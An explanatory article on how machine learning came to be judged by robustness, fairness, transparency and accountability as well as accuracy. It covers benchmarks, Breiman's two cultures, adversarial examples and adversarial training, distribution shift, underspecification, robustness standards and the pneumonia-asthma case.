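# Trustworthiness of machine learning as a requirement: fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability beyond accuracy

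## Accuracy as the measure of success, and what it leaves out (before 2013)

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Lenders use it to score loan applicants, hospitals to read scans and phone makers to recognise speech. For decades researchers judged these systems mainly by their accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct on data not used to build the system. From about 2013 a series of results showed that accurate systems could be fragile, opaque or more error-prone for some groups than for others, and engineers, standards bodies and legislators began to require other properties as well. The main ones are robustness, fairness, transparency and accountability, usually called trustworthiness when taken together.

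### Training, testing and two kinds of error

A model is the rule that training produces. A lender, for example, might have records of past borrowers that list facts about each person (income, debts, years in the same job) and whether they repaid or defaulted. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions closely match the recorded outcomes. But a model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise the records, including their chance patterns, and still predict badly for new applicants. Statisticians call this overfitting. The standard remedy is to train the model on one part of the data, the training set, and score it on the rest, the test set.

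A model that predicts default can be wrong in two ways. It can flag someone who would have repaid, which is a false positive, or pass someone who goes on to default, which is a false negative. Each has its own rate:

- false positive rate = false positives ÷ everyone who in fact repays
- false negative rate = false negatives ÷ everyone who in fact defaults

Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives together. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants will default. A model that approves everybody makes 100 errors, so it is 90% accurate. Its false positive rate is zero, but its false negative rate is 100%, and it doesn't help the lender tell which applicants will default.

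### Shared data and the leaderboard

Test scores from different laboratories are hard to compare if each laboratory uses its own data. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace the practice of sharing a test to the early 1960s, when several American groups were trying to make computers read handwriting. Two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. They then tested other researchers' methods on these characters, and one that its inventors, Bledsoe and Browning, had reported as 78.4% accurate was only 19.6% accurate. Bledsoe later trained on the characters of 40 of the writers and tested on those of the other ten, which was probably the first documented split into training and test data. Highleyman mailed copies of the data to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping, but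 warned that a proper standard should be better thought out and more complete than his.

Shared tests became a tool of research policy in the 1980s, partly because of earlier embarrassments in machine translation and speech recognition. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation, and in a 1969 letter he accused speech recognition researchers of living on glamour and deceit. Funding dried up in both fields. When Charles Wayne started a new speech programme in 1986 at DARPA, the US defence research agency, he had all participating groups work on one fixed task, with common training and test material and an automatic metric agreed in advance. Liberman's *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of the IBM speech researcher who had pioneered this approach, recalls participants complaining that the constant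 evaluations made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

The approach still worked, for reasons that Liberman considers mostly organisational. A ready-made task with its data made it easier for newcomers to start, and groups that had pursued separate problems now shared one. Most importantly, scores that rose slightly every year gave funders proof of progress through decades without a profitable product. Speech recognition and machine translation became usable through a very large number of small improvements, and researchers needed a common score to check whether a gain of 1% was real.

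Public competitions spread the method further. In the 2000s, Netflix offered a million dollars for the best predictor of its customers' film ratings, and the website Kaggle later hosted hundreds of contests, each with a public leaderboard ranking entrants by score. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best previous result on a relevant benchmark, meaning a shared dataset plus a metric.

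Benchmarks have well-known weaknesses. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) point out in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that few of the datasets were collected to test a particular hypothesis. Repeated use of the same test set also leaks information about it. A contest entrant can submit random guesses, keep those that score well and combine them, and so rise on the leaderboard without looking at the data. In the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year, three-million-dollar contest, a method like this might have moved an entrant from around 150th place into the top ten of the public leaderboard, although that leaderboard did not determine who won the money.

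*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that model rankings carry over surprisingly well from heavily reused test sets to other data. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching the photograph collection ImageNet in size but differing from it as much as possible otherwise. When they retrained the main image models on ImageNot from scratch, the ranking was the same. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. A leaderboard from that era was therefore decent evidence about which of two models was better, but poor evidence about how often either would be right in a particular bank or hospital, which is what a buyer usually needs to know.

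### Breiman's argument, and models that tie

Breiman (2001), a statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, made the best-known case for judging models by their predictions. In *Statistical Modeling*, he divided statisticians into two cultures. He estimated that 98% of them assume a simple random process generated the data, fit a model of that process, and draw conclusions from the fitted model. The other 2%, along with most researchers in the young field of machine learning, treat nature as a black box and judge an algorithm only by how well it predicts new cases.

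Breiman objected that most statisticians drew conclusions about their model, and that these may be false of nature if the model represents it poorly. The usual checks would not reveal the problem. When he simulated data with a known amount of curvature, standard tests accepted a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Any kind of model can instead be tested on unseen cases, where poor predictions would count against it.

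Two of his consulting jobs show how he applied it. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to forecast ozone in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead. Breiman's team had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables, and they trained on the first five years and tested on the last two. The project failed because the false alarm rate was too high. The agency also wanted to tell whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a cheap laboratory measurement. Breiman randomly split 30,000 known compounds into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. A decision tree (a flow chart of yes–no questions) was right on 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without. Overall accuracy was not quite enough even for Breiman, since the ozone project failed because of one kind of error, and he reported the chlorine results separately for each class.

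The two splits also test different things. Holding back the last two years tests whether a pattern from one period continues into the next. A random split tests performance on data like the training data, which fits the one assumption Breiman found in the field's theory, that all the data are drawn independently from a single unknown distribution. That assumption may not hold once a model is in use.

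Breiman openly acknowledged that improving a model's accuracy can make it harder to interpret. Growing a hundred decision trees on varied versions of the data and letting them vote, a method called a random forest, cut the error on one letter-recognition task from 12.4% to 3.4%. For interpretability, he graded the single tree A+ and the forest F. He had once shown a tree about trial delays to some Colorado judges and overheard one say he had always known that the people in a certain district were dragging their feet. Nobody could have seen that pattern by looking at a hundred trees. Breiman advised pursuing accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

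Other statisticians disagreed. In the discussion printed with the article, David Cox answered that predictive success is not the primary basis for choosing a model, and he distrusted formal methods of choice that ignore the broader objectives. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac sided with Breiman and said that business often worked this way already. They disagreed partly because they had different uses for models in mind. A scientist who wants to know why ozone forms needs more than a forecast, but a card company approving payments may need little else unless a customer asks why it refused a payment.

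Accuracy cannot always settle the choice between models, because many quite different models can have nearly the same error. In his own article, Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of 30, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He worried that each gives a different picture of which variables matter. Equally accurate models can also differ in which people their errors affect.

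Suppose a lender tests two models on 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and each model makes 100 errors.

| | Errors in A (of 800) | Errors in B (of 200) | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80 | 20 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Second model | 40 | 60 | 5% | 30% | 90% |

On a leaderboard they tie. The overall error rate is an average in which each group counts according to its size:

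overall error = 0.8 × (error rate in A) + 0.2 × (error rate in B)

Because group A is four times as large as group B, lowering A's error rate by one percentage point offsets raising B's by four. The second model's error rate is 5 points lower than the first's on A and 20 points higher on B, so both models make the same number of errors. If the second model had made 99 errors instead of 100, a developer who cared only about accuracy would have had to prefer it. With equal weight on the two groups, the first model's error rate is still 10%, but the second's is 17.5%. The data do not determine which weighting to use. The table also doesn't show which kind of error the second model made on the 60 people in group B. The lender may have turned away reliable borrowers or lent money to bad risks, and an applicant and a shareholder would view those errors differently.

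### What engineers ask of ordinary software

Engineers of conventional software had long separated functional requirements, which state what a system must do, from non-functional requirements, which state how well or under what constraints it must do it. For example, "classify each loan application" is a functional requirement, and "answer within two seconds" is a non-functional one.

The US Air Force paid for an early attempt to organise the second kind. Its managers could specify and check a program's functions, cost and schedule, but they learned how good the program was only after they began using it. *Factors in Software Quality* (McCall, Richards and Walters, 1977) proposed a hierarchy with three layers. The top layer contains eleven factors that a buyer cares about: correctness, reliability, efficiency, integrity (control over unauthorised access, roughly security), usability, maintainability,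 testability, flexibility, portability, reusability and interoperability. The middle layer contains criteria, the attributes of the software that produce each factor, and the bottom layer contains metrics that an inspector can count. Later international standards for software quality kept the hierarchical form.

In this scheme, accuracy is one of four criteria of reliability, along with error tolerance, consistency and simplicity, and reliability is one of eleven factors.

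McCall and colleagues also assumed that the factors conflict. Code that controls access to data makes a program slower and larger, and intricate optimisation makes it faster but harder to maintain. Which factor should take priority depends on what the software is for. The people who rated Air Force systems for McCall's team put reliability at the top for spacecraft but lower for a test laboratory, where being able to move software between machines could matter more.

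A companion paper, Cavano and McCall, in *A Framework for the Measurement of Software Quality*, explicitly avoided boiling quality down to one measurement. They imagine two programs for the same task. Program A runs 10% faster than Program B, has 5% fewer errors and costs 20% less, so it looks like the better program, until one learns that B's developers had to fit it into half the memory. Their own method gives a separate rating for each factor, as a weighted sum of measurements:

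r = c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + c₃m₃ + …

Here r is the rating of one factor, such as maintainability. Each m is a measurement, such as how often some construct appears in the code, and the weights c come from a statistical fit to past projects.

Software engineers had a broader list of qualities to care about than machine learning researchers did, but shaky measurements for most of them. Cavano and McCall admitted that researchers had confirmed or refuted few of their metrics, and the 1977 validation rested on two Air Force systems. Machine learning researchers had a single number that was easy to measure and that everybody accepted, which helps explain why people who had to show results focused on it.

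Engineers also had not agreed on what a non-functional requirement is. In *On Non-Functional Requirements*, a 2007 conference paper, Glinz listed thirteen entries from textbooks, standards, a thesis and websites, and found that they differed in substance as well as wording. They differed on whether legal constraints counted and on whether a non-functional requirement had to cover the whole system or could apply to a single function. He also showed that rewording a requirement can change its classification. "The system shall prevent any unauthorized access to the customer data" is non-functional under every definition in his list. If it is reworded to say that the database admits only users with a valid name and password, it describes a function, though the concern is still security.

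Glinz's remedy was to classify requirements by the concern behind them, using questions asked in a fixed order. A requirement is functional if it was stated to specify behaviour, data or inputs. Otherwise, it is a performance requirement if it was stated to limit timing or volume, a quality requirement if it was stated to secure a specific quality, and a constraint if it narrows the solution in any other way. A non-functional requirement is then an attribute of a system (performance or a specific quality) or a constraint on it.

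### Where a learned system fits

In a payroll program, functional requirements are fairly easy to separate from qualities such as speed and security. The tax tables determine the right answer for every employee, and a wrong answer is a defect that someone has to repair. A loan model has no such table, because nobody can write down beforehand which applicants will default. The developer supplies examples and expects the finished model to be wrong some of the time. "Classify each application as likely or unlikely to default" is still a functional requirement, but a coin toss would meet it. A useful model differs from a coin toss in how often it is right. This is a matter of degree, so somebody has to set a threshold, as they would for response time.

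On this view accuracy is a quality. Robertson and Robertson's definition, one of those Glinz collected, explicitly lists it as one, alongside speed. One can also argue that it is not, since correctness in the Air Force scheme means meeting the specification and the user's objectives, and a model that is wrong half the time hardly does its job. The classification matters less than its consequence, which is that if accuracy is one of several qualities, whoever specifies the system has to decide how much of it to give up for the others instead of maximising it by default.

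Glinz's point about rewording applies here too. "Error rates in groups A and B shall differ by at most two percentage points" specifies a quality. "The system shall not take the applicant's postcode as an input" is a rule about data, and is probably a functional requirement by his first question. Both may come from the same worry about group B, but a model could easily satisfy the second and fail the first.

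The loan model can illustrate the qualities that later frameworks place beside accuracy. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident, as in a recession, or by design, as when applicants learn which answers raise their scores. Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how people or groups are treated. Researchers measure it by several criteria, which can conflict, and the gap between 5% and 30% in the table is the simplest sort of evidence of a problem. Transparency means that people who need information about a system, its data and its outputs, such as a regulator or a rejected applicant, can get it. Accountability means that identified people must answer for the system and can face consequences. It is a property of the organisation around the model, so testing the model alone could not establish it.

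Trustworthiness, the collective name for these requirements, is different from trust. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on something despite the risk that it fails, whereas trustworthiness is the thing's own ability to meet the expectations of the people with a stake in it, in a way that someone can verify. Either can exist without the other. The loan officer may accept everything the second model puts out because 90% sounds good, and a colleague may override a sound model out of a general dislike of computers. Advertising could raise trust without changing the model. Philosophers dispute whether machines are the kind of thing one can trust at all, but a requirement can bind only the system and its makers, so engineers and legislators try to specify trustworthiness rather than trust.

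### What researchers said they valued

Machine learning papers took up little of this vocabulary, even well after 2013. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences from the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, marking every property presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 papers, generalisation (doing well on new data or tasks) in 89, building on past work in 88, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. Although the annotators looked specifically for a set of ethical principles and user rights, they found no paper that mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

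One paper discussed possible negative effects, another mentioned them, and the other 98 did neither. Sixty-eight papers did not mention any societal need that their work might serve, and only four made a rigorous case linking their work to one.

Some of the papers that did not discuss harm had little reason to. One presents efficient algorithms for projecting a vector onto a geometric shape, and it is hard to say what harms it should have discussed. But the sample also included papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video, and those did not discuss harm either. The coding involved judgement. Agreement between annotators was moderate on the values in a given paper, but substantial on whether a paper discussed harm and on which values were most common. The researchers chose highly cited papers because such papers shape the field, so the percentages may not hold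 for less influential work.

On closer reading, Birhane and colleagues found that many papers defined performance as correctness averaged over individual predictions, with every case counting equally, and gave no reason for the choice. They object that equal weighting is a value judgement that can disadvantage people who are scarce in the data, such as the group B applicants in the example of the two loan models. They add that writers used words such as "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for higher accuracy, so a safer model with the same accuracy would not have counted as an improvement.

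By the end of their period, robustness, one of the other properties, had begun to count as a kind of performance that could be scored. One of the sentences they quote to illustrate the value of performance describes a training procedure that reaches "high robust accuracy", which means accuracy on inputs that an adversary has deliberately altered.

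## Robustness: accurate models that fail on altered or new data (from 2013)

Researchers had studied how altered messages get past spam filters since at least 2004, but testing models on deliberately altered inputs became common only after an experiment on many-layered neural networks, which had recently taken the lead in image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change in the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They succeeded with every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the changes were hardly visible to people. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, the network labelled every image correctly before the change and "ostrich" after it. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

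Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. When Szegedy's team added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, the network still labelled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes less than a tenth as strong made it mislabel every digit.

The changes also carried over between networks. Digits altered to fool one small network caused a 20% error rate in another with different layer sizes, although stronger random noise caused no errors in that network. Many altered digits also caused errors in networks trained on entirely separate data. The weakness therefore wasn't specific to one training run, and an attacker without access to a company's model may be able to develop altered inputs using a model of their own.

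### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that starts from the simplest kind of model. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most a small amount ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε, because then all the changes push the score the same way. The score moves by

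ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The limit on each input stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the effect on the score grows with n.

A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. If every weight has size 0.1 and the attacker shifts each pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score moves by about 0.78. If the shifts go up or down at random instead, most of them cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.03. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and with weights of the same size, the same invisible shift moves the score by about 150.

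Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep deep networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train. If so, an attack designed for a linear model should also work on a deep network. Their fast gradient sign method calculates whether raising each pixel's value would increase or decrease the network's error, then shifts every pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that increases it. This takes a single calculation per image. On handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25, one of the better networks of the time misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

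The success of the attack does not prove the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation directly on networks that are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and bend at the borders between regions. An image and its altered version lay in different regions, although the linear explanation predicts that they should lie in the same one. The networks also bent more often along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. The explanation is exact for linear models and led to an attack on deep ones that takes little computation, but it is probably not the whole reason deep networks fail.

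Because the attack took little computation, Goodfellow's team could also use it to build a defence. They generated fresh adversarial examples throughout training and gave them the same weight as the ordinary ones, a method called adversarial training. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size barely helped. The error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, so at this point robustness seemed to come with a small gain in accuracy.

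### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned adversarial training into a precise objective. Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that give the lowest average loss L, a measure of error, over inputs x with correct labels y. They replaced the loss on each input with the highest loss that an attacker could cause:

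minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

δ is the change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For colour photographs, the paper defines S as every change that moves no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The defender solves the outer minimisation against an attacker who solves the inner maximisation.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry's team approximated it. Starting from a random point near the image, their algorithm takes several small steps in whichever direction raises the loss fastest, pulling the image back inside the permitted range after each one. The network then trains on the result as if it were an ordinary image. Goodfellow's attack takes only one step. When the team trained networks against large single-step changes, the networks adapted to that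 attack and had no resistance to the many-step version.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. With ordinary training, their larger network classified 95.2% of test images correctly. An adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but only 45.8% after a 20-step attack. Its accuracy against the single-step attack was 56.1%, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is named. Any attack can miss changes that a better one would find, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure.

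Several published defences seemed effective until researchers tested them properly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same four attacks on every CIFAR-10 model and records a lower score if another attack achieves one. Four of the listed defences have a robust accuracy below 2%. Another fell from 18.5% to 7.4% under standard attacks, one of which researchers restarted 30 times.

The current leader comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who trained a very large network on 300 million synthetic images. The leaderboard's figures show how far adversarial training has come:

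| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a top score of 75.28%, for a modified version of Bartoldson's network, but a tailored attack lowers it to 73.10%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks Bartoldson's model first. The standstill since 2024 may be partly due to a lack of new entries. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports further gains for smaller networks, again from a form of adversarial training.

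More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson's team trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% robust accuracy, and reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. In a small study, the team showed people the images that had fooled its best model and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted, so a perfect score on this test is not a sensible target.

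### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Mądry's network lost about eight percentage points of accuracy on unaltered data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which some such loss is unavoidable. Each case has a label, +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +η for one class and −η for the other, where η is tiny.

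A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging many removes most of the noise. With 10,000 weak features and η at 0.03, the sign of their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. The strong feature alone is right only 95% of the time, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would do better with the average. But an attacker who can move every feature by 0.06, twice η, can shift the weak features exactly onto the bell curve of the wrong class. The same shift hardly changes the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1.

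Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every possible classifier on this task. If the strong feature is right with probability p, and the classifier's error rate on unaltered data is δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ p ÷ (1 − p) × δ

With p at 95%, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data can be right on at most 19% of attacked cases, and one that is 96% accurate can be right on at most 76%.

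The figure of 19% comes from counting the cases where the strong feature contradicts the weak ones. In unaltered data this happens about 5% of the time, and the weak features are nearly always right. A classifier with an error rate of 1% can therefore follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. After the attack, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in about 95% of cases, and the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot tell these conflicts from the natural ones, so it still follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all cases. In the remaining 5% of cases, both sorts of features point to the wrong label. More training data would not raise this limit, because the conflict between the features is part of the task.

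The theorem applies to an invented task, and real images may be different. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections. It defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart. The usual attack changes each pixel value by at most 0.031, about a seventh of that distance.

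A classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose every image in one class is at least 2r from every image in any other class, and an attacker changes an image by less than r. The altered image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so a rule that picks the nearest class always gives the right label, whether or not the image was altered.

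Applying this rule, however, requires knowing every image that could belong to each class. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured only the images in the collections. They blamed the loss of accuracy on existing training methods. The most robust methods they tested did much better on training images than on new ones, and a standard remedy for overfitting narrowed that gap.

Training may be unable to find a robust and accurate classifier even if one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) contains a theorem about a family of tasks, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. One learning algorithm reaches 100% ordinary accuracy on every task, but every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy across the family, about as good as a coin toss. Bartoldson's study with people raises a separate doubt about Yang's nearest-class rule,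 which would give every attacked image its original label, even when people now see the image as something else.

So the theory does not show that the loss is inevitable for real images, but in practice it has persisted. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones, matching them by network design where possible, although about half of the matches were approximate. Models robust to the same kind of attack as Mądry's were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, models robust to changes up to half as large were 8.5 points less accurate. Only two of the 186 beat their match, each by about 0.4 points. Bunzel points out that a company might accept a loss of two points for protection against attacks but find a model that loses ten points unusable. He adds that papers on robust models rarely give the ordinary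 model's score, so readers can't tell how much accuracy was lost.

### New data without an attacker

Accuracy also falls when nobody is trying to fool the model. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website at around the same time, and hired workers through the same online marketplace to check the labels. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, although the models should have scored about the same as before. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

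Chance could not explain this, since with 10,000 new images it accounts for only about one point either way. The obvious suspect was the reuse of the old test sets, which researchers had been tuning their models against for almost ten years. But in that case the newest models, which had benefited most from the tuning, should have lost the most. They lost the least. On ImageNet the scores lay close to a straight line:

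new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scores 70% on the old test scores about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% scores about 68.6%. Each additional point on the old test corresponds to slightly more than one point on the new one. The models' ranking hardly changed, and it also held up later on the ImageNot data.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original scores almost exactly. A small difference in how people select photographs can therefore change accuracy by more than ten points. When a hospital buys software to read scans, its own scans will usually differ from the developer's test set more than the two sets of photographs differed from each other.

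In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern much more widely. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate under distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the training data. The correlation was strong across different network designs, training settings and amounts of training data. Besides variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the tests covered satellite images, wildlife photographs and a task of judging how an object is positioned.

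This correlation is the best evidence for the old habit of judging models by accuracy alone. If it held everywhere, a developer who wanted a model to cope with new conditions could pick the one with the highest test score. That model would still lose accuracy in the new conditions, but it would remain more accurate than its rivals.

The correlation does not hold everywhere. Miller's team found it weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that errors in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can make the correlation negative, so that models with better test scores do worse on shifted data. Medical records and loan files often contain both. High accuracy on unaltered data also gives no protection against a deliberate attack. The ordinary model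 on RobustBench scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A correlation across models with very different scores also doesn't help a buyer choose between models with the same score. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data and nothing in the procedure determines which one it produces.

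The researchers trained the same model repeatedly on the same data, varying only choices that should not matter, such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The resulting models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. The researchers then ran stress tests on the models, each of which checked how they handled one kind of change that matters in practice. The experiments covered image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patient records, using systems of the quality that companies deploy. In all four areas, the stress test results depended on the arbitrary training choices.

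Suppose a hospital trains five copies of a scan reader that differ only in their random seeds, and all five are 90% accurate on held-out scans. On scans from a new machine, one copy might still reach 88% while another falls to 70%. If all five had fallen to 75%, the likely cause would be harder scans or training data that lack something the task needs. A wide spread means that the data allowed a good solution but the training procedure found it only by luck. D'Amour and colleagues stress this difference because it changes the remedy. When the spread is wide, the hospital could test all five copies on scans from the new machine and keep the best one.

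Breiman had noticed that repeated training runs give different models of equal accuracy, but he worried mainly about how to interpret them. The differences between these models also change how well they work in use, and can change which people their errors affect.

This is consistent with Miller's results. Raising accuracy from 70% to 90% will probably improve performance on new data, but two models at 90% may still behave quite differently on that data. Test scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but the final choice requires testing the models under the conditions the buyer expects.

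### What a robustness requirement has to name

The experiments suggest that a usable robustness requirement has to name the kind of change, its size, and how much performance may fall. "The system shall be robust" names none of these, so no one can check it. For the loan model, the requirement might read, "If applicants overstate their income by up to 5%, accuracy shall fall by no more than two percentage points." A recession is another kind of change and needs its own clause and test, perhaps on records from the last recession. For a chatbot, the change might be a rewording of the same question.

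Whether a model passes a robustness test can depend on the kind of change, its size, and how much loss of accuracy is permitted. The networks of 2013 would have passed a test with mild random noise but failed one with an attack of the same strength. Mądry's digit network withstood changes up to the size used in its training, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon beyond that size. Experiments can't determine the permitted loss, because it depends on how much harm an error does and who bears it.

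International standards have begun to call for the same information. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, and ISO (2025) circulated a draft of its third part, on statistical methods, for comment in December 2025. Under the draft, developers first specify which changes the system should withstand and how strong those changes may be, then set thresholds and justify them in writing. Before release, they test each change separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. Once the system is in use, they regularly collect new data and repeat the check, more often where the risks are higher. Inspectors need details like these to apply a legal duty such as Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires some systems to be robust.

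The draft also distinguishes unusual conditions inside the system's intended domain from conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, a cheap microphone is a problem inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. A change in the mix of users can also make an unchanged model less accurate. If groups A and B in the earlier loan example began to apply in equal numbers, the second model's overall error rate would rise.

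The second part of the series, from 2023, deals with formal methods, which can prove that no change within a defined range alters the output. Such a proof covers every attack within the range, including those that nobody has invented yet. These proofs require a lot of computation, however. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists the verification of robustness among problems that are NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Huang and colleagues note that models designed to be provably robust also tend to be slower or to do worse under actual attack than adversarially trained ones. One such model on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% but classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

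Statistical methods measure performance on a sample of altered inputs. They can cover fog, accents or worn-out sensors, which are hard to define precisely enough for a proof, but they can miss rare failures. A developer can sensibly use proofs for small, well-defined changes and sampling for the wider range of conditions.

A robustness requirement also needs to set a minimum accuracy on unaltered data. A loan model that approves everybody would pass any stability test, because altering an application never changes its output. Training can produce such a model unintentionally. When Mądry's team trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks ended up giving every image the same label.

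## Transparency and accountability: accurate models whose reasons are unknown (from 2015)

A model can score well by learning a pattern that is true of the data but dangerous to act on. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described such a case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

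Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

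Test accuracy could not reveal this fault. The asthmatics in the test set had gone through the same hospitals and received the same intensive care, so the rule predicted their outcomes well, and deleting it would probably have lowered the score. The project required predicting how asthmatics would do without intensive care, and the records contained little evidence of this. More test data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Using the model would also have caused a distribution shift, because it would have changed who got treated.

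Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said the model was good for health insurers but needed repair before it guided treatment. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the usual care, with which asthmatics do well.

The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the neural networks, such as retraining them without asthmatics. They still rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but as a single negative coefficient that was easy to find and change.

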